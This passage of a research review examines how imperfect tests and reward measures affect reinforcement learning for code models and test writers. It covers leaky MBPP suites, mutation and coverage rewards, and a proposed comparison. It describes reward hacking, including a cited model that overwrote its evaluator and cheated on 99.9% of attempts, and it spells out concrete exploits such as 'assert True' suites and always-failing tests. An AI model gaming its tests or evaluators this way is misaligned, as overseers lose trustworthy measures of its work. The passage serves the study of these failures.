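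The error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome well. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, they halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the results got worse because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Training can also collapse when *J* is positive at the start, since the model can change its answers until most of them exploit the error.

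A gap in a test suite is usually harder to exploit than a keyword because it helps on fewer problems. Leaving out the century rule helps only with leap years, while the word "python" earned a reward on every problem. The keyword results are more relevant to tricks that work across many tasks, such as tampering with the tests. In an experiment by Wu and Tang that Gupta and Joshi describe, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It eventually cheated on 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

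### The MBPP experiment

Zhang (July 2026) measured how gaps in an existing test suite affect training by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, about 3 per task. In the other, the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task, replaced the originals. Both sets of runs used the same five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang then tested the models on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval tasks, always using the extra tests.

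Zhang preregistered the main analyses by specifying them in writing before seeing the results. The results of these analyses are confirmatory, while those from analyses Zhang chose later are exploratory and deserve less trust, because anyone who tries enough analyses will find a striking result by chance.

In the main confirmatory comparison, the models trained with the extra tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on their lead is 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the limit for a small effect. Scoring every model with the extra tests probably favoured the models trained with them, which makes the small lead stronger evidence that the extra tests made little difference.

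However, the models improved only slightly in both sets of runs, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. A lead of 1.5 points would have been most of that improvement, and even 0.75 points would have been more than a third. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect in percentage points, but the weaker tests could still have reduced the improvement by a sizeable fraction.

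The original tests did inflate the reward. Models trained with them collected 8.37 points more reward with no matching gain on the held-out tasks, so judging progress by the training reward would have overestimated it.

### Predicting where wrong programs earn rewards

Before training the model, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from it and ran both the original and the extra tests on them. A task's "leakiness" is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. Over all tasks, leakiness was 15.3%.

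A task's leakiness predicted how often the programs rewarded on it during training failed the extra tests. The Spearman rank correlation between the two was 0.80, or 0.79 after allowing for task difficulty. On the 77 training tasks that the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. These results are confirmatory too.

A program can fail the extra tests without being wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang classified all 2,821 recorded cases from the main experiment and found that the program was wrong in 47.57% of them, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. In the rest, the program failed because of a faulty extra test, an input outside the task's rules, a difference in convention or a resource limit. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more of these exceptions.

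The share of cases that are truly wrong also depends on the weight given to each task. If every task counts equally, the share is about 81%. The weighting matters because some of the tasks with the most cases have faulty extra tests.

Zhang preregistered criteria for success, then repeated the experiment with two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B. Whether the replication succeeded would depend on the DeepSeek-Coder result.

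| Result | Type of result | Qwen | DeepSeek-Coder | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and training | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra failures among rewarded programs on leaky tasks | Confirmatory | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Truly wrong programs among those failures | Exploratory | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Lead from extra tests on leaky held-out tasks | Exploratory | 1.60 points | −1.39 points | Positive but uncertain |

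DeepSeek-Coder met all three criteria, one of which required at least 10% of the cases to be truly wrong. The average effect was small in all three models when Zhang combined the two benchmarks. On the MBPP tasks alone, Llama's results were too uncertain to rule out a lead of 1.5 points.

The result in the last row doesn't replicate. For Qwen, training with the original tests seemed to do more harm on held-out tasks that were themselves leaky, but five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and DeepSeek-Coder's difference was in the opposite direction. All three experiments come from the same author, who discloses that language models wrote and ran much of the code and drafted the paper, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

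### Selecting old mistakes or learning new ones

A weak suite could reward wrong programs in two ways. In the first, which Zhang calls selection, the model already makes certain mistakes and the suite fails to penalize them, which wastes rewards. In the second, learned exploitation, the model learns during training which mistakes pass and makes them more often, so the problem can get steadily worse.

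The MBPP runs look like selection, although most of this evidence is exploratory. In the main experiment, about 14.5% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be chance. Zhang also identified 11 cases where a characteristic wrong output kept earning rewards. In 9 of them, the untrained models' wrongly accepted programs already produced that output at least as often. In the largest case, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on a single way to pass the tests.

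Equal rewards help to explain this, because they give the model no direct incentive to replace a correct program with a wrong one that also passes. The incentive is stronger in groups where every passing program is wrong, because all the positive advantage then goes to wrong code. According to the extra tests, this happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass. The model could therefore have learned to exploit the tests, but the share of these groups didn't grow.

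To check whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang ran a second preregistered experiment, training the two replication models for 800 steps with three seeds each, and again found no sign of growth. The evidence against growth is good for DeepSeek-Coder but weak for Llama, where the experiment would have missed a 4-point rise about 63% of the time.

### Why did other studies find larger gains?

Models trained on improved datasets have scored 2 to 4 points higher than models trained on older tests. Several differences could explain why Zhang's gap was so much smaller.

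The older tests in those studies were probably worse than MBPP's. In the HardTests study, 39% of the programs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that passed TACO's tests were wrong. On MBPP, 15.3% of the untrained model's passing programs failed the extra tests, and perhaps half of those were wrong. Replacing the MBPP tests therefore removed fewer wrong rewards.

Most of the other studies also changed something besides false acceptance, so part of their gains may not come from catching more bugs.

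In Zhang's experiment, the extra tests replaced the original ones, so a program could earn a reward despite failing an original test. Only 1.4% of the programs rewarded under the extra tests had failed an original one. False rejections by the extra tests may have mattered more, since many of the disputed programs were not truly wrong.

Model size and task difficulty may also matter. The other studies used contest problems, where a program can fail on rare cases or run too slowly, and models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. MBPP problems are short, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model may not be able to make much use of better feedback. A larger model might also learn to exploit gaps in the tests that a small one can't find.

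Training length is a less convincing explanation. Two of the other studies found gains within 65 and 100 steps, although the amount of data per step can vary greatly between studies. Longer training could still matter for learned exploitation, which Zhang tested only up to 800 steps.

### How many tasks accept a wrong solution?

Rajan's 2026 audit covered larger programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, two collections in which a model changes an existing code base. Zhang reports that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Gupta and Joshi give matching figures of at least 25.0% for R2E-Gym and 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker succeeded on 28.5% of the tasks with repeated attempts and 18.4% with a single attempt.

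These percentages depend on the attacker, and a task that accepts one wrong patch may reject nearly every mistake a model would actually make. For training, the share of passing solutions that are wrong matters more. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) measured this share on SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks based on real software issues. Even after the researchers cleaned the tasks, 26.1% of the 1,854 different patches that passed were wrong by a conservative rule, and another 37.3% were unclear.

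That is much worse than on MBPP, so the small effect Zhang found may not hold for tasks of this kind. Rajan had proposed a training experiment comparing repaired tasks with untouched ones, and Zhang ran a version of it on MBPP. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no training studies of this problem for coding agents.

Repairing tests can introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the model-written repair tests in the audit were defective and rejected the reference patch. Concentrating on the tasks with the worst tests and checking those repairs carefully may help. On MBPP, Zhang estimates that repairing the tests of just 18 tasks would remove about half of the apparent false acceptances.

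### Wrongly rejected programs

In theory, a false rejection leaves a correct program unrewarded but doesn't reward a wrong one. If a suite rejects some correct programs at random, *a* falls and learning slows. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the slowdown is worst near the end of training. If *a* is 1 and *J* is positive, the share of wrong programs eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time. If *a* is below 1, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*, because correct programs keep failing and the few wrong ones stand out less.

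A recurring false rejection can be harmless if the model learns to avoid it. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

If the suite rejects every correct program for a task, the model learns nothing from the task unless a wrong program passes. Training then favours the wrong program, as with S3.

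Rejections of this kind seem to be common in SWE-Gym. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports an audit of 2,001 tasks, which found that 55% had tests that could reject correct work. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. In the original collection, the problem affected 74% of the tasks the model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

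Difficult tasks might simply have worse tests, but the researchers also repaired some of the tasks by stating the missing requirement. On those tasks, the same model passed 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. Some tasks that look too hard for a model are therefore just badly specified, and a training run that filters out unsolved tasks would discard them.

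Most of the direct evidence on how false rejections affect training comes from mathematics, where automatic checkers often reject a correct answer because of its format. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting naturally occurring false rejections raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the training updates to compensate for both false acceptances and false rejections. One version of their method needs only the false rejection rate, which it estimates during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, these adjustments added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

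There is much less evidence for code. Rad and colleagues compared false acceptance and false rejection only as random noise. Plesner and colleagues tried unequal error rates, but their method altered whole groups at once, so swapping the two rates left the advantages essentially unchanged. The closest evidence from real test suites is the RobustTests experiment, where leaving out the validator that screened for illegal inputs lowered performance by 1.8 points. That change also altered which tests were in the suite, so the drop may not come entirely from false rejections. A direct experiment would add known invalid tests to a sound suite, keep the same wrong programs failing, and measure how much less the model learns.

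## What happens when test writers are trained on these measures?

Researchers can train a test writer the way they train a code model, by rewarding suites that score well on a chosen measure. A measure that indicates test quality reasonably well may stop doing so once a model learns to raise it, because some ways of raising it don't improve the tests.

The table shows scores for five suites for the leap-year function. The mutation score covers M1, M2 and M3, and leaves out M4 because it is equivalent. A mutant counts as killed whenever a test fails on it, even if the test also fails on the correct function.

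| Suite | Valid tests | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assert True` | 100% | 0% | 0/3 | none |
| 2000, 1900 and 2024, each checked with `is not None` | 100% | 100% | 0/3 | none |
| The same three calls, then `assert False` | 0% | 100% | 3/3 | rejects every program |
| 2023 (False) and 1900 (False) | 100% | 75% | 3/3 | B1 |
| S2 | 100% | 100% | 3/3 | B1 and B2 |

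Each of the first four suites gets a perfect score on at least one measure, but only S2 accepts the correct function and catches both bugs. A model may not find these shortcuts, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally. It therefore matters whether researchers have observed an exploit in training or only anticipated it.

### Validity

The simplest reward is the share of tests that pass on the reference solution:

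reward = valid tests / all tests

When validity is the only reward, a suite containing only `assert True` earns the maximum. None of the four recent projects described below uses such a reward, so this exploit is only a prediction in their case.

A milder version does appear in *Ockhamareto*, by Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026). As a baseline for their own method, they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with GRPO and a reward of 0.2 × validity + 0.8 × mutation score. On TestGenEval-Lite, which uses code from large Python projects, the share of valid tests rose from 46.7% to 76.7%, but the mutation score fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. By the formula, the average reward would still have risen from 0.226 to 0.262, because validity was easier to raise, even though it counted for only a fifth of the reward.

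The model had trained on single functions, not on code from these projects. On new functions like those in its training data, validity rose from 27.6% to 42.0% and the mutation score from 14.5% to 18.9%.

### Coverage

By 2024, researchers had trained test writers with simple rewards. PyTester's reward combined correct syntax, successful execution and code coverage. RLSQM, short for Reinforcement Learning from Static Quality Metrics, rewarded properties that a tool can check without running the test, such as whether the test contains an assertion and calls the function under test. The `is not None` suite above would score well on all of these measures.

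Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, used a coverage reward to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to write tests for a given solution. In their first version, a suite in the wrong format earned −1. Any other suite earned 1 plus one of the following:

- −2 if the tests crashed
- −1.5 if they ran but failed on the correct solution
- the branch coverage, from 0 to 1, if they passed

The model was rewarded for coverage, and it learned to test ordinary inputs but overlooked many boundary cases. Each extra point of coverage earned the same reward, although the last few branches are usually the hardest to reach.

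The researchers replaced the coverage *c* in the last case with

(exp(α*c*) − 1) / (exp(α) − 1),

where a larger α shifts more of the reward towards high coverage. With α = 3, a coverage of 0.5 earns 0.18 and a coverage of 0.9 earns 0.73. Going from 0.9 to 1 therefore adds 0.27, compared with 0.10 under the linear reward. On MBPP+, this change raised branch coverage from 89.8% to 96.8%.

The curve probably didn't cause this improvement. The published settings list only two suites per problem in each GRPO group. In a group of two, the suite with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however far apart their rewards are. If both suites pass, the one with higher coverage gets the higher reward with or without the curve, so the curve couldn't have changed their advantages. If the settings are right, the improvement came from something else, perhaps chance differences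 between training runs.

A test suite can cover all the code and still miss serious bugs. Shi, Guo and colleagues give an example of a suite that earned the full reward. The function under test counts how often a person adding two numbers by hand has to carry a 1. The suite checks 123 + 456 (no carries), 555 + 555 (three) and 123 + 594 (one), and covers all the code. A program that forgets to add the carried 1 to the next column would pass all three tests, but it would report one carry for 999 + 1, where the right answer is three.

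The trained model also wrote fewer assertions, averaging 2.41 per suite on HumanEval+ (the EvalPlus version of HumanEval), down from 4.38 before training. The researchers suggest that each extra assertion adds a risk of failure. Once the tests cover every branch, another assertion can lower the reward but not raise it. The researchers present the drop as a gain in efficiency, but one would also expect it from a reward that doesn't measure how much the tests check.

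The tests did become more useful for choosing between programs. Shi, Guo and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write up to 100 programs for each HumanEval+ problem and chose the one that passed the most suites. The chosen program was correct 55.75% of the time with tests from the untrained model and 72.14% of the time with tests from the trained model. CodeRM-8B, the much larger test writer introduced earlier, reached 72.13%, although only 32.83% of its tests passed on the correct solution, compared with 85.94% for the trained model. Much higher validity therefore made no difference to selection here, probably because voting across many suites makes up for individual bad tests. The researchers acknowledge that their tests are better at filtering out wrong code than at confirming that code is correct, and suggest adding mutation in future work.

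### Mutation score

A reward equal to the mutation score encourages a model to keep adding tests, because a valid extra test can kill more mutants but can't bring any back. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, therefore reward each test only for mutants that the earlier tests in the suite missed. The *t*-th test earns

- a fixed penalty if it fails on the reference solution
- −0.5 × exp(*t*/10) if it passes but kills no new mutants
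- 0.05 × quality + 3 × (weighted count of newly killed mutants) otherwise

(The paper gives the last weight as 3 in one place and 1 in another, and the penalty for a failing test as either −1 or −10.) The suite's reward is the sum of its tests' rewards divided by the square root of the number of tests.

The penalty for redundant tests addresses an exploit that Zhu and colleagues observed. Without the penalty, the average suite grew from 6.14 tests to 14.20, while the mutation score stayed high.

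The quality score is higher for specific assertions, such as checks for an exact value, than for vague ones. It has an upper limit because a model might otherwise raise it just by adding more assertions, though the paper reports no case of this.

The limit applies only to the quality score, and the rest of the reward also favors putting many assertions in one test. Suppose four tests kill five mutants each, all with a weight of 1. Ignoring quality, their rewards add up to 60, and dividing by the square root of the number of tests gives 30. If the model puts the same assertions into a single test, the suite checks the same things but the reward is 60. Zhu and colleagues don't report the number of assertions per test, and neither do Huang, Harman and colleagues, who also reward small suites. Their suites may therefore have fewer tests partly because each test is longer.

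Penalizing redundancy can also discourage useful tests. With only M1, M2 and M3 as mutants, a test on 2023 kills M1 and M3, and a test on 1900 kills M2. Every further test is redundant and penalized, including the test on 2000, the only one in S2 that catches B2. The two-test suite has a perfect mutation score, but a function that returns False for every year would pass it. Adding more mutants, such as one that returns False on line 3, would rule out that function. But a test can still look redundant because no mutant resembles the bug it would catch.

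### More mutants killed, few more programs selected

Zhu and colleagues started from CodeRM-8B, so comparing it with their trained model shows what the training changed. On HumanEval+, the share of mutants killed rose from 45.53% to 74.03%. The researchers then used each model's tests to choose among ten programs that Llama 3 8B had written for each of the 164 problems. The number of problems for which the chosen program was correct rose from 75 (45.73%) to 80 (48.78%), a gain of only 3.05 percentage points. With 20 programs to choose from, the number rose from 101 to 103.

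Gains of five and two problems could be chance. The results for Qwen3-14B, a larger general-purpose model, also suggest that the link is weak. Its tests killed 58.69% of the mutants, more than CodeRM-8B's, but using them to select a program gave a correct one for only 73 problems with ten candidates per problem and 91 with 20.

Several things could explain why the two measures moved so differently. For 49 of the problems, none of the ten programs was correct, so no test could have helped. Many of the wrong programs probably fail on ordinary inputs too, so rejecting them wouldn't require a test that detects a change from `<` to `<=`.

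Another difference is that the test writer works from a correct solution during training, whereas during selection it writes a suite for each of several candidates, some of them wrong. Each candidate gets one vote for every suite it passes. If the candidate is B1, the test writer may wrongly assert that 2100 is a leap year. Training it to check a program's behaviour more strictly could make its tests better at catching bugs, but also more likely to require buggy behaviour.

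The mutation scores may also exaggerate the improvement. They seem to use the same mutation rules as the training rewards, which would mean the model was trained on similar mutants. To save time, the training system also ignores any mutant that a preliminary check doesn't mark as "vulnerable", the paper's term for mutants that a simple test can kill. If that description is accurate, the model was never rewarded for killing the subtlest mutants, and those may matter most when choosing between nearly correct programs.

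### Rewarding a suite that always fails

Ockhamareto, the system that Huang, Harman and colleagues published in August 2026, starts from the same quality score as their baseline:

quality = 0.2 × validity + 0.8 × mutation score

A suite that doesn't run gets zero. The researchers give coverage no weight. They argue that coverage adds little information beyond mutation score because the two are highly correlated, and that rewarding it encourages tests with assertions like `is not None`.

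If a test's kills counted even when the test fails on the correct program, a suite that always fails would score 0 for validity and 1 for mutation, and receive a reward of 0.8. A suite with only valid tests would need a mutation score above 75% to do better. A suite with one failing test and four trivial valid ones would have a validity of 80% and receive a reward of 0.96. A suite with only valid tests would need to kill more than 95% of the mutants to beat that.

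Ockhamareto has a partial safeguard. Besides scoring the whole suite, it adjusts the advantage of the tokens in each test. A test that passes on the reference gains credit for the mutants it is the first to kill, while a failing test gets a penalty and no credit for kills. The paper doesn't state whether a failing test's kills still count towards the suite's mutation score, but the results suggest that they don't. On TestGenEval-Lite, only 46.7% of the untrained model's tests were valid, so at least 53% of its suites must have contained a failing test. If those kills had counted, the mutation score would have been around 50% or more, but it was 16.6%. The same software scores the suites during training, so the model probably never had the chance to use this exploit.

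The weights can still make it worthwhile to risk an invalid test. Suppose a suite has two valid tests and the model is choosing a third. A safe test would kill no new mutants. A harder test has a 50% chance of being valid, and if valid it would kill another 10% of the mutants. The harder test adds 0.04 to the expected quality score through mutation and subtracts about 0.033 through validity, so it is the better choice if we ignore the separate penalty for failing tests. But if the suite alone is used to grade programs, adding the harder test creates a 50% chance that every correct program fails.

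The table shows how this balance worked out in training. Each cell gives the share of valid tests, then the share of faults caught. The faults are mutants, except on CodeContests, where they are wrong programs people submitted. All results, including those for the researchers' own version of MIST-RL, use Qwen3.5-4B.

| Training | UnLeakedTestBench | CodeContests | TestGenEval-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
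| None | 27.6%, 14.5% | 13.8%, 11.6% | 46.7%, 16.6% |
| MIST-RL | 72.7%, 31.3% | 64.1%, 32.4% | 85.0%, 18.4% |
| Ockhamareto | 68.8%, 49.9% | 61.5%, 44.6% | 57.6%, 23.1% |

The CodeContests results are the most encouraging, because the model trained only on mutants and still caught many more real human mistakes. However, more than a third of its tests there were invalid, and the paper doesn't report how often a whole suite accepts a correct program. On all three benchmarks, Ockhamareto catches more faults than MIST-RL but writes a smaller share of valid tests. The comparison also counts only the first five tests in each suite, which discards about 60% of the other models' tests but few of Ockhamareto's.

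Larger models showed the same pattern. As size increased from 4 to 9 to 27 billion parameters, the trained models caught more of the mutants on UnLeakedTestBench (49.9%, 54.3% and 61.0%), but a smaller share of their tests were valid (68.8%, 64.2% and 60.1%). Before training, the larger models had written more valid tests than the smaller ones.

### A bonus for short suites

Ockhamareto adds a bonus for suites that offer a good trade-off between quality and size. One suite dominates another if it has at least as high quality and no more tests, and is better in at least one of these respects. In each GRPO group, suites that no other suite dominates get a bonus of 0.15, plus up to another 0.15 for having fewer tests.

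Huang, Harman and colleagues state that a suite that sacrifices quality to stay small earns no bonus, because a larger, better suite will dominate it. But by their definition, a larger suite cannot dominate a smaller one. A suite whose only test is `assert True` could earn 0.2 for validity and 0.3 in bonuses, unless another one-test suite in the group is better. A dominated suite with only valid tests would need a mutation score above 37.5% to earn more than this total of 0.5.

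The trained model wrote about three tests per function, and its mutation score on UnLeakedTestBench was higher with the bonus (49.9%) than without it (40.0%). Doubling the bonus made the suites shorter and lowered the mutation score to 47.2%. The right suite size also varies a lot between functions. In a sample of 100 functions, adding tests typically brought little benefit after the third, but that point ranged from 1 to 14 tests and was unrelated to the function's length or complexity.

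### Rewards for telling right programs from wrong ones

Instead of mutants of a correct solution, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (September 2026) uses wrong repairs. An agent writes both a repair for a software issue and a test for it. The training system collects wrong versions of the repair, along with other failed attempts at the same issue, and checks them against trusted tests. The agent's test then earns

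share of wrong repairs rejected + 0.5 if it rejects them all + *h*,

where *h* is −0.5 if the test accepts the agent's own repair when that repair is wrong, −0.25 if it rejects the repair when it is correct, and 0 otherwise. This is only part of the total reward. A correct repair earns another 3 points, so an agent can't make up for a wrong repair with a good test.

The printed formula gives a high score to a test that always fails, although the paper states that the penalty for rejecting a correct repair stops such a test from looking useful. The test rejects every wrong repair and scores 1.5, the maximum, if the agent's own repair is also wrong. If the agent's repair is correct, the test still scores 1.25. A test that accepts a correct repair and rejects six of eight wrong ones scores 0.75. The always-failing test scores higher because the formula's main term is a fault-detection rate.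 It would score zero on *J*, but calculating *J* for each issue requires correct repairs as well as wrong ones.

The model doesn't seem to have learned this exploit. The researchers tested several versions of it on a fixed bank of repairs that included both correct and wrong ones for each held-out issue.

| Training | Wrong repairs rejected | Correct repairs accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 68.0% | 0.38 |
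| Imitating examples | 73.0% | 72.0% | 0.45 |
| Then rewarding correct repairs only | 78.0% | 74.0% | 0.52 |
| Then rewarding good tests too | 87.4% | 80.0% | 0.67 |

One possible reason is that the agent can run its test on its own repair and has up to three rounds to revise both. It also starts by imitating sensible examples, so it may rarely write a test that always fails.

Normally, a test gets credit for detecting a wrong repair only if an assertion fails. When the researchers opened another loophole by also giving credit for crashes, the share of accepted repairs that were correct fell from 41.7% to 33.0%. The paper doesn't show the resulting tests, so it is unclear whether the model learned to cause crashes or learned less because the reward was noisier.

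In the main version, an individual assertion gains extra credit for detecting wrong repairs but loses none for rejecting correct ones. Another experiment added a penalty for rejecting correct repairs, which raised their acceptance from 78.0% to 84.0%. The rejection of wrong repairs stayed about the same (88.0%, up from 87.4%).

### Overfitting to a pool of mutants

A model that trains against the same kinds of mutants for long enough can learn which inputs kill them without getting better at finding other bugs. For example, a model trained on mutants that change `<` to `<=` learns to test boundary values, but not to check whether the programmer wrote "divisible by 1,000" instead of "divisible by 400".

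*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* compares four sources of mutants. The first column of results shows the share of training tasks on which the tests killed every mutant. The second shows the share of mutants the tests caught in a new set, which the researchers generated only after finalizing the tests.

| Source of training mutants | Training tasks with no surviving mutants | New mutants caught |
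|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 100% | 66% |
| Rules and an untrained model of the same size | 99% | 71% |
| Rules and a model from the same family | 95% | 78% |
| Rules and Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 85% |

The tests that scored highest in training caught the fewest new mutants. Once the model had a perfect score on the fixed rules, it had nothing left to learn from them, but it still missed a third of the new mutants. The paper doesn't specify which model wrote the new mutants. If they resembled Claude's, that would favour the version in the last row, but that version was also better at judging real repairs. Of the repairs it accepted, 41.7% were correct, compared with 35.0% for the version trained on fixed rules.

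The next table shows how well the full system transfers to other kinds of mistake.

| Source of wrong repairs | Rejected before reinforcement learning | Rejected after |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation rules used in training | 80% | 91% |
| Mutation rules not used in training | 73% | 84% |
| Mutants from a model not used in training | 68% | 79% |
| Real failed repairs by other systems | 62% | 74% |

The fall from 91% to 74% looks like overfitting, but there was a similar fall before reinforcement learning. The real mistakes were harder to catch from the start, and training improved every row by 11 or 12 points. (The paper doesn't explain why the rate for real failed repairs is 74% here and 87.4% on the fixed bank, which also contains real failed repairs.)

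The practical remedy is to vary the wrong programs and keep adding new ones. ATGen got better results with bugs from ordinary attempts, which supports using real mistakes where possible. Systems such as CURE and Code-A1 train the code model and the test writer together, which also provides a changing supply of programs. However, the two models could come to share misunderstandings.

### The missing experiment

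None of these projects trains the same model separately on each measure and tracks, during training, whether its tests catch real bugs and accept correct programs. Huang, Harman and colleagues test their finished models on human mistakes but don't report whether whole suites accept correct programs. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* reports both kinds of error but doesn't try coverage or validity as a reward. Zhu and colleagues, like Shi, Guo and colleagues, measure how well tests select programs, but voting can hide bad tests in that process.

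A direct comparison could work like this:

1. Start several training runs from the same model, with the same tasks and number of steps. Reward one group of runs for validity, one for branch coverage, one for mutation score, one for the fault-detection rate on a pool of wrong programs, and one for *J*. Repeat each with at least three random seeds.
2. Save the model at regular intervals and have it write suites for held-out tasks. Use them as written, without removing invalid tests.
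3. Run every suite on real wrong programs from sources that played no part in training, and on several correct programs per task that solve it in different ways. Report *a* and *f* at each interval, alongside the reward.
4. Read a sample of the suites from the start, middle and end of training, to see which tricks the model has learned.

If the reward keeps rising while *f* stops falling or *a* begins to drop, the model has started to exploit the measure. The intermediate results matter because a measure may be useful for the first few hundred steps and harmful afterwards, and a single test at the end would not show that change.

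The comparison needs many tasks. With one bug for each of 1,000 tasks and detection rates near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the experiment could miss a difference of 3 or 4 points. Using the same tasks for every model would help, because some of the chance variation would cancel out.

Before training any models, researchers could run a cheaper experiment to check whether the higher-scoring suites for a function are also the ones that catch its bugs. For their study of suite sizes, Huang, Harman and colleagues sampled 50 suites from each of four models for each of 100 functions, but scored them only on mutants. Researchers could run a similar collection of suites against real bugs.
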